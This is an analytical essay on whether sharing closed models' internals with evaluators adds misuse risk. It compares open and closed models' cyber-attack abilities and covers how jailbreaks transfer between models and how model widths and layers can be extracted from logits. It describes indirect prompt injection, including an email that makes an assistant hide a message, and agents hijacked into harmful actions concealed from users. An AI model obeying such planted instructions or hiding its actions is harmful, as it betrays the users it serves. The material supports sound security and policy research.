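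In July, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. But Kimi K3 finished the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. The two best closed models finished in six and seven attempts out of ten.

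The difference between a one-in-ten and a seven-in-ten success rate matters less to a criminal who attacks thousands of badly protected firms and needs to breach only a few than to one who wants a particular, watchful target. If each attempt really has a 10% chance, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance that at least one works. But an intruder in a real network might get only one try, whereas a model can fail on the range without consequence because there are no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

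On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, but the benchmark gives credit for partial progress such as making the program crash. Attackers most want "arbitrary code execution", the ability to run any instructions on the victim's machine. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models averaged 20.

An open model crossed that line soon afterwards. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran its own tests, so these counts shouldn't be compared with the two institutes' 20 out of 41. Anthropic also sells closed models and gains if customers think open ones are dangerous.

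Still, other tests found serious ability in the same model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model.

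By the autumn, open models had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on one test. But a lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared.

### Astra and Zero Energy

By then the best closed models had improved further, and GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. That level is a threshold too. It depends on whether a model can find and exploit new flaws in well-defended systems, which an average score can't establish. The nearest published result for an open model comes from Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is the same kind of work, but GLM-5.3 worked with human researchers, and the tests covered far fewer products.

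AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended.

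AISI expects to test other laboratories' models later, so these scores can't yet be compared with an open model's. If the usual lag of four to seven months held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI warned in July that its lag estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that closed models made in April, and the same caution applies to Astra.

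A November comparison by the evaluation company Vals of DeepSeek and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, suggests that the gap widens as tasks get harder. DeepSeek completed 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins and the OpenAI model about 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek scored 21 out of 31 and the OpenAI model 27. Each attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with the OpenAI model.

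### Does the added risk expire?

Someone who favours access can reply that a gap of months makes the added risk temporary. Under the formula for added risk, the closed model's internals help a misuser only until an open model does the job equally well. For example, a stolen copy of the best closed model from February might help a misuser a lot in March but very little by September.

This is right for any one model, since the risk from sharing it ends once an open model matches it. But developers keep releasing new models, so a programme that always gives evaluators the latest one continues to carry risk, because no open model has matched it yet.

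The published lags may also be shorter than the lead an attacker would gain by stealing a closed model. Evaluators often want to start before release. If they get a model a month early and open models trail public releases by six months, an attacker who steals it gains a seven-month lead over open models. Developers may never release their strongest models widely. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports Epoch's caveat that the measured gap is probably too small because of unreleased closed models.

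Expiry also depends on open developers continuing to publish their models. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A two-week delay hardly affects the gap. But Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, recommend that extra checks start at lower capability levels for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can control an open model after release. If open developers took that advice and kept their most dangerous models private, the gap would persist in the abilities that matter most here.

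### Access to older models

A developer can wait to give outsiders white-box access to a model until an open model matches it for every serious misuse. The closed model's abilities then offer a misuser nothing new, even if the developer's latest model is far ahead, so the risk of their misuse is a weak reason to refuse access. A retired model is an even better candidate, because a leaked list of its weak points wouldn't directly endanger a live product. Its internals might still reveal how the developer builds its current models, which is a separate reason for caution.

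A fixed waiting period would be simpler but riskier. Mythos Preview would have qualified seven months after April 2026, even though the only evidence that any open model had matched it was one near-tie on ExploitBench.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a rule based on matching would work. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 had matched it on AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's cyber measure. On The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 only up to step 11 and then stalled. A developer would have shared Opus 4.6's internals that summer if it went by the averages, but would have waited if it went by finished attacks. By October, Kumari could report that GLM-5.3 had taken full control of the target program in 4% of the tasks on another Anthropic test, where Opus 4.6 had succeeded at none. The case for sharing Opus 4.6's internals was strong by then with respect to cyberattacks, but the developer would need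 separate evidence for biology.

An open model has to be comparable for the people who might misuse it. Few criminals own the hardware to run the largest open models, but they can pay someone else to run them. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt on one of its ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. Criminals also seem interested. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's refusals.

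### What a few months are worth to defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their most capable cyber models partly to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar tools spread. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already made this policy obsolete. Test results suggest that was premature, since the best open model then averaged 11 of the 32 steps that Mythos Preview had completed.

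Even a short head start can matter a lot. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla may have benefited more than most. According to a post reproduced by Mediafax, a paper found that 13 large American firms with early access disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more when compared with other large firms outside China.

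Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. *a year to fix security*, a September 2026 essay on the shrinking head start, calls deployment the hard part. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks show that people can now do this with an open model. Browsers mostly update themselves, but a hospital may take months to update its systems. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic of open releases said that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week.

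Suppose a closed model can find a new class of flaw. It leaks from an evaluator one month after its release, and an open model matches it six months after that release. A browser maker that protects its users by the end of month two has one extra month of exposure. A hospital that needs a year to protect itself has five extra months, because without the leak it would have been safe until month six. With a 1% chance of such a leak, the hospital's expected loss is about a day and a half of protection. That average is small, but an actual leak would expose thousands of slow organisations at once.

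If the developer waits until month six to give evaluators access, a leak doesn't put the browser maker or the hospital at any extra risk, because both already face the risk from the open model.

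## Do attacks developed on open models work on closed ones?

Instead of waiting for an open model to catch up with a closed one, an attacker can develop prompts on the open model and use them to try to make the closed one help. If these prompts usually work, outsiders can already get at the closed model's abilities, and its internals would add little. But the closed model's gradients would give an attacker something that no open model can if the prompts usually fail.

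A developer has a better case for refusing access to its model's internals if the model resists attacks developed on open models, because an attacker could gain more from the internals of a model that is harder to break without them.

Even an attack that transfers is less useful to a misuser than a helpful-only copy of the model would be, because the provider can still monitor the conversation and close the account. Jailbreaks also significantly reduce a model's abilities, according to research cited in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025).

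### Misusing a model and attacking a product

A fraudster who wants help writing a scam can use an open model instead of a closed one, but a fraudster who wants to subvert a particular company's assistant needs an attack that works on the model behind it. One such attack, indirect prompt injection, involves planting instructions in something the assistant will read, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark an urgent message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the assistant's summary.

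When the target is a closed product, an open model is useful only for practicing the attack, however capable the model is. The baseline, meaning what attackers can do without the product's internals, is therefore whichever works better: attacks that transfer from open models or attacks tried directly on the public product. It doesn't depend on how many months open models trail closed ones.

The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body founded by the closed-model developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The draft uses a marginal-risk baseline. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if existing models and tools already let an attacker do the same. It scores three, the maximum, if the jailbroken model is about as useful for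 cyberattacks as one with no safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

The same test doesn't work for attacks on a product, because an attack can make a customer's assistant hide an email even if it gives the attacker no new ability.

### Why attacks transfer

Different companies train their models on much the same text, and the models come to represent it in similar ways. Angell and his co-authors tested whether this similarity explains transfer. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and collected ten replies to each. To compare two models, they fed both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which prompts had the most similar activations in each model. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbouring prompts in models A and B, the similarity of the models is the share of neighbours they have in common:

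$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

How well a jailbreak worked on one model was always a good guide to whether it would work on a very similar model, but for less similar models it was sometimes a poor one.

The researchers then made models more alike through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's replies. They trained a "student" on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, adding some of the student's own refusals so that it would still be able to refuse. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, attacks developed on the student worked better on the teacher after distillation than before.

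An attacker with an ordinary account could try the same thing on a closed model, using only replies that contain nothing for a filter to block. This would raise the baseline even if nobody shared the model's internals. However, the teacher models in the experiment were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on a frontier model.

Models from the same developer also tend to share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analysed an earlier competition, found similar patterns of vulnerability between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. This complicates the proposal to give researchers the internals of retired models, because knowing an old model's weaknesses might still help someone attack its successor.

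How well an attack works on a model's successor probably depends on whether both come from the same pretraining run, the long first stage of training on general text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training and measured how often each one complied with 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run broke on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. Repeating the pretraining on the same data with a different random seed lowered the correlation to 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779.

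When two models came from different pretraining runs, the same one of 91 attack templates was the most effective on both in only 27% of pairs. But the most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. An attacker who relies on one prompt may therefore have to replace it, while an attacker with a large collection loses little. These findings may not apply to commercial models, because the models tested had at most a billion parameters and developers put far more work into protecting their commercial models.

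### Why attacks fail to transfer

Some attacks hardly transfer between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. The researchers used gradients to create images that would make a model answer harmful requests. The images always worked on the models they were made for but almost never on others, even when the researchers optimised one image against eight models at once. The study found transfer only between near-copies, such as models that started from identical weights and shared much of their training data.

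Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two models can give the same answer to every prompt while encoding it in different internal coordinates. An attack written in words goes through each model's encoding, so it can work on both. An attack that pushes the activations in a particular direction depends on the coordinates, so the same push may have a very different effect in another model. They argue that a picture acts more like a push on the activations than like text in the models Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

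They illustrate this with a simple model whose output is $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ numbers representing the input and $w$ is a list of weights. A second model computes the same function after randomly rotating the representation. The push that does the most damage to the first model has an effect on the second that averages, ignoring its sign,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

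of its original size when $H$ is large. With $H=4{,}096$, that is about 1.2%, and the push is as likely to work in the attacker's favour as against it. Real models aren't random rotations of one another, as the similarities that Angell's team measured show, so this is an extreme case.

An attack that changes a model's activations directly can't be carried out through a chat window, so an evaluator's leaked notes on one would be of little use to the public against the live product. The attacks that matter for deciding what access to give are prompts, which an evaluator could find using the closed model's gradients and anyone could then type in.

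Prompts also fail to transfer because developers differ in how thoroughly they train their models to resist attack. A prompt that barely beats a weakly defended model may fail against a better defended one. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed systems. The closed product may also have filters that the open model lacks, and an attacker practising on the open model can't find out what those filters would catch.

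### Success rates on closed models

In the best-known demonstration of transfer, Zou, Wang and colleagues (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023) developed adversarial prompts on two open models and tried them on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompts worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2.

That method no longer works well on closed models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven ways of developing prompts on the open model Qwen3-8B. The 2023 method succeeded 2.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the paper's own method succeeded 64.0% and 71.3% of the time. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on another Qwen model succeeded 41–44% of the time on two open models from other developers, and less often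 on closed models.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition to attack AI agents, which can use tools, write code or operate a computer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, they generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

| Study | Attacks came from | Closed target | Success rate |
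|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention-Guided Reward* | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% |
| | | o4-mini | 64.0% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |

The first two studies tested whether a chatbot would answer harmful requests, and the third tested whether an agent would obey a stranger's hidden instructions. Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 20.8% of the time in the chatbot test and 1% of the time in the agent test. On this evidence, developing attacks on an open model helps people misuse some closed models, but it did almost nothing to help them hijack the best-defended agents.

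The competition probably understates what a determined attacker could do with an open model. Participants typed their attacks into a web page and couldn't use Qwen's gradients. Any attack that beat Qwen could enter the pool, but someone targeting Claude would keep only the strongest, which Angell's results suggest transfer best. But other features of the test made transfer look easier than it is. Participants could adapt a trick that worked on one model for use on another. The organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters, and they ran each attack only once per model. Many attacks failed when repeated, even on the model they had originally beaten.

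The organisers were confident enough in the lack of transfer to publish 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. They shared the full set of attacks with AISI and CAISI, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models.

The closed models in the table all date from 2025, so their results are a poor guide to how well GPT-6 Astra or other current models would resist these attacks.

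Attacks transferred much better in the other direction, from a more robust model to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. An evaluator who used a very robust model's gradients to find prompts that beat it might therefore find prompts that also beat many weaker models. If those prompts leaked, they could also harm other companies' customers, whom a developer might overlook when estimating the risk to its own product.

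### Breaking closed models without their internals

A defender of access can reply that this matters little, because people break well-defended models without internals or an open model to practise on. In the agent competition, only 0.5% of direct attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but that was enough to make the model carry out 13 of 37 harmful actions at least once. Trial and error did better against Opus 4.5 than reusing attacks that had worked on Qwen.

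Chatbots are also vulnerable to attack. UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. However, its testers are experts and the institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI on security, so a criminal might not do as well.

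The marginal risk depends on how much effort the internals would save. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, estimated the cost of breaking four closed models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Breaking Grok 4.5 in every field cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000.

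Access to the internals of Grok 4.5 could save an attacker at most $58 on finding a jailbreak. For Claude Fable 5, it might save thousands of dollars, which matters more to a lone criminal than to a government. These estimates are for an attacker with little skill. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

Developers concentrate their defences on the most dangerous requests. Davies reported that breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. The time needed to break the best-defended models had also risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Black-box attacks are therefore harder for biology than for most other misuse, so access to the internals could make more difference there.

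Some evidence suggests that even partial information about a closed model helps attackers. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used numbers returned by Google's fine-tuning service to guide prompt injections against Gemini models. The injections succeeded 65–82% of the time.

The success of black-box attacks shows that researchers can find some flaws without seeing a model's internals, but not that they can find all of them. Casper and colleagues describe black-box methods as unreliable for detecting failures that ordinary tests miss, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer might still argue from these attacks that researchers would learn little from the internals, but would then have trouble claiming that attackers would learn a lot.

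### What the internals reveal about filters

A model's weights, activations and gradients describe the model but not the classifiers around it. An evaluator can use the gradients to look for a prompt that the model will answer, but they won't know whether a classifier would block it. They can learn how the model would behave if the classifiers failed, and so how much the product's safety depends on them.

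Some filters read the model's activations instead of its text. An evaluator who can see those activations lacks the filter's weights, but could train a similar filter and practise attacks on it.

A developer worried mainly about attacks on the live product could therefore share the model's activations and gradients but withhold direct access to the classifiers used as filters. Charnock and colleagues' highest access level includes the classifiers too. Without that access, a prompt that leaked from the evaluation would still have to get past filters that the evaluator couldn't study closely. This wouldn't stop a dishonest evaluator from misusing the unfiltered model during the evaluation.

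Filters are also quicker to change than the model. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses* reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic responded with an updated classifier, which it claims blocks that attack in more than 99% of cases. A developer that learns of a leaked prompt in time may be able to block it without retraining the model.

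## What can be learned only from the closed model?

Open models do not reduce the risk of revealing a closed model's weights or its developer's training recipe, because no open model contains them. A rival who wants to know how a particular closed model works therefore cannot use another company's model instead, whereas a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can. For these secrets, the baseline for measuring added risk is what the closed product already reveals to paying customers, which is quite a lot.

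| Secret | What someone could do with it | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without safeguards, sell it or publish it | The developer and the public |
| Architecture, such as the number and width of the layers | Estimate the model's size and cost, copy design choices | The developer |
| Training methods | Build a comparable model sooner | The developer, and the public if the new model is dangerous |
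| Training data | Copy the selection, look for unlawful material in it | The developer, and people whose private details it contains |
| Safeguard design | Find prompts that get past the filters | The public and the product's users, then the developer |

White-box access reveals some of a closed model's architecture but much less about its training. Anyone who receives a layer's activations can count them to learn the layer's width. But many people have downloaded open models whose developers never published the training data or process, and they haven't been able to reconstruct either in full, apart from passages that a model has memorised.

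A developer can therefore decide separately whether to disclose information about its training data. At the fullest level of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe, evaluators learn what share of the data falls into each category, how the developer filtered it and which contractors supplied human-written examples. Competitors could copy those methods, but an evaluator doesn't need this information to study gradients.

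A developer could lose a lot from outside scrutiny of its training data while everyone else gained. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They add that auditors may need training data to judge whether a developer complied with copyright law.

Companies also lose know-how through their employees. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI developers regularly hire researchers from one another.

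### Working out a model's width from its scores

Even an ordinary customer could once measure part of a closed model's architecture exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the public interface to find the width of five OpenAI models. The width, or hidden dimension, is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each token.

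Just before it produces an output, a model holds a hidden vector $g$ of $h$ numbers. It multiplies this by a fixed matrix $W$ to get one score, or logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wg$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One of Meta's LLaMA models, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Its 32,000 scores all depend on only 4,096 underlying numbers, which leaves a pattern in the scores.

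A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words shows the pattern. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose three prompts produce the hidden vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 5). The attacker can't see $W$ or the hidden vectors, only these scores:

| Word | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | 5 |
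| fish | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| owl | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The third column equals the first plus twice the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because any pair of numbers is a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The rank is the number of columns needed to build all the others. Here it is 2, so the attacker concludes that the width is 2. In a model of width 3, the third prompt would almost certainly have produced a column that was not a mixture of the first two.

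With $n$ prompts, the columns of scores form a matrix $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors. Then

$$\text{rank}(Q) \leq h,$$

and the two are equal if both $W$ and $H$ have rank $h$, which in practice requires at least $h$ varied prompts.

Rounding errors mean that no real column is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore calculated the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of significant values rose with the number of prompts and levelled off at 2,048. The method was off by at most one on five of the six open models tested. On GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers then found that the model was using only 757 dimensions.

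The scores also give away most of $W$ itself. In the toy example, the first two columns of the table are

$$WG, \quad \text{where } G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker doesn't know $G$, so they have the final layer only up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover $W$ exactly from the scores of a standard language model. They also showed that an attacker could in principle cut the number of unknowns in $G$ from $h^2$ to about $h^2/2$, but they had no efficient way to do it.

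Commercial services didn't return every score. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bonus $B$ to the score of any token they chose. A big enough bonus could push four chosen tokens into the top five, next to a reference token $R$. If $y$ is the log probability that the service reports, then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B,$$

because both log probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels. By repeating this four tokens at a time, the researchers recovered the whole list of scores for a prompt, relative to the reference token.

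| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment in advance, confirmed that all five widths were correct, and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack costs about ten times less when a user can both set a bonus and see log probabilities, so one defence the paper suggested was to forbid using the two together.

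Extracting the final layer did the developer little harm. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that layer contains 4,096 × 32,000 weights, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers and no immediate practical consequences of learning the final one. A competitor would mainly get a better idea of the model's size.

Charnock and colleagues cite this attack as a danger of showing evaluators log probabilities. In January 2024, though, any customer with a few hundred dollars could have carried it out, so giving evaluators access would not have added to the risk. It can add to it now only because the companies have restricted what their customers can do.

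### How activations fill in the rest

An evaluator who sees activations can go further than Carlini's team did. Suppose the toy model's interface shows the hidden vectors as well as the scores. The word "cat" has two unknown weights, $a$ and $b$, and the first two prompts give

$$3a + b = 3, \qquad a + 2b = 1.$$

The only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which is the exact first row of $W$. It does not depend on the unknown matrix $G$.

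The same calculation can recover any matrix the model multiplies by, as long as the evaluator sees its inputs and outputs. Carlini and colleagues couldn't recover matrices below the final layer because the operations there aren't all linear, but an evaluator who sees the activations on both sides of each matrix can solve for them one at a time. A matrix with 4,096 inputs requires 4,096 sufficiently different input vectors. A model computes a vector for every token it reads, so in principle one long document could supply enough, although rounding would make the recovered weights less exact.

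Casper and colleagues warn that an interface can let an evaluator work out weights it never releases. Sharing a few of the weights directly is probably safer, since nobody can calculate the other 99% of a model from 1% of it. But suppose an interface multiplies a weight by its incoming activation and returns 6. An evaluator who already knows that the activation is 3 can calculate that the weight is 2. Neither number reveals the weight by itself, so a developer has to consider everything an evaluator has received, including answers to earlier requests. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a request and have someone adjudicate.

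Gradients can leak information in a similar way. The gradient for a weight is the incoming activation multiplied by an error signal, so a list of gradients reveals the activations up to a scale factor. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used gradients to copy a two-layer network almost exactly.

No published attack has come close to rebuilding a frontier model this way. Charnock and colleagues cite one study for the danger of reconstructing weights, but by Carlini's description it recovered only a private final layer on top of an otherwise public model. The algebra still suggests that unlimited access to raw activations would be dangerous, which is a reason to restrict that access, perhaps with a cap on queries. This concern applies much less to analyses that run on the developer's own servers, because a probe trained there can return a single accuracy figure without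 releasing the millions of activations used to compute it.

### Copying a model through ordinary conversations

A rival can use distillation to copy much of what a model does without learning any of its weights. American developers have complained about this since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025.

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after that release, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. Just Security quotes the company's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and used third-party routers to get round its access restrictions. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*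 reports that OpenAI also told the committee that Chinese developers had moved beyond copying models' written-out reasoning and now combined synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic expressed high confidence in these attributions, but they rest largely on its own records, such as IP addresses and request metadata.

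The US government took up the complaint in April. According to ASIS International, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation and claimed that it lets them deliberately strip out security protocols. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy, and claimed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

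Some of the advisory's details look wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also reports that distillers buy logs of other people's conversations with the models, and that developers can do little to stop this by banning accounts.

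It is unclear how much the copying helped. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't quantify them precisely. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150–400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of the fine-tuning datasets for Olmo 3, an American open model. That much data could noticeably improve a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

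Interconnects still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' success, because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies, yet its models are among China's most powerful. That comparison uses only Anthropic's count, so it misses anything DeepSeek took from other developers.

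Copying has since become harder, at least from Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new defences had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90–99%. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that this figure comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

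### Would internals help someone copy the model?

They would help to some extent, because probabilities contain more information than text. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the model gives "located" a probability of about 1.6%. Someone would need about 6,000 sampled replies to estimate that figure to within a tenth of its value, but could get it from the logits with a single query.

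Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Interconnects notes that this isn't possible through commercial interfaces, which don't return the full distribution. An evaluator with full logits would therefore have information that MiniMax did not get from the 13 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to it.

But The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic considers the most valuable data for distillers to be the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers. Charnock and colleagues include access to this kind of reasoning in AL1, their most basic access level. If a developer already lets evaluators read raw reasoning, fear of distillation is a weak reason to refuse them activations.

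An evaluator who made 100,000 queries would also collect less than 1% as many exchanges as Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. Each exchange would be more useful for copying the model if it included logits or activations, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much more useful for a frontier model. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than ordinary distillation does. A researcher could measure how much the extra data helps by comparing three identical student models trained on the same prompts, one with the teacher's text, one with its probabilities and one with its activations.

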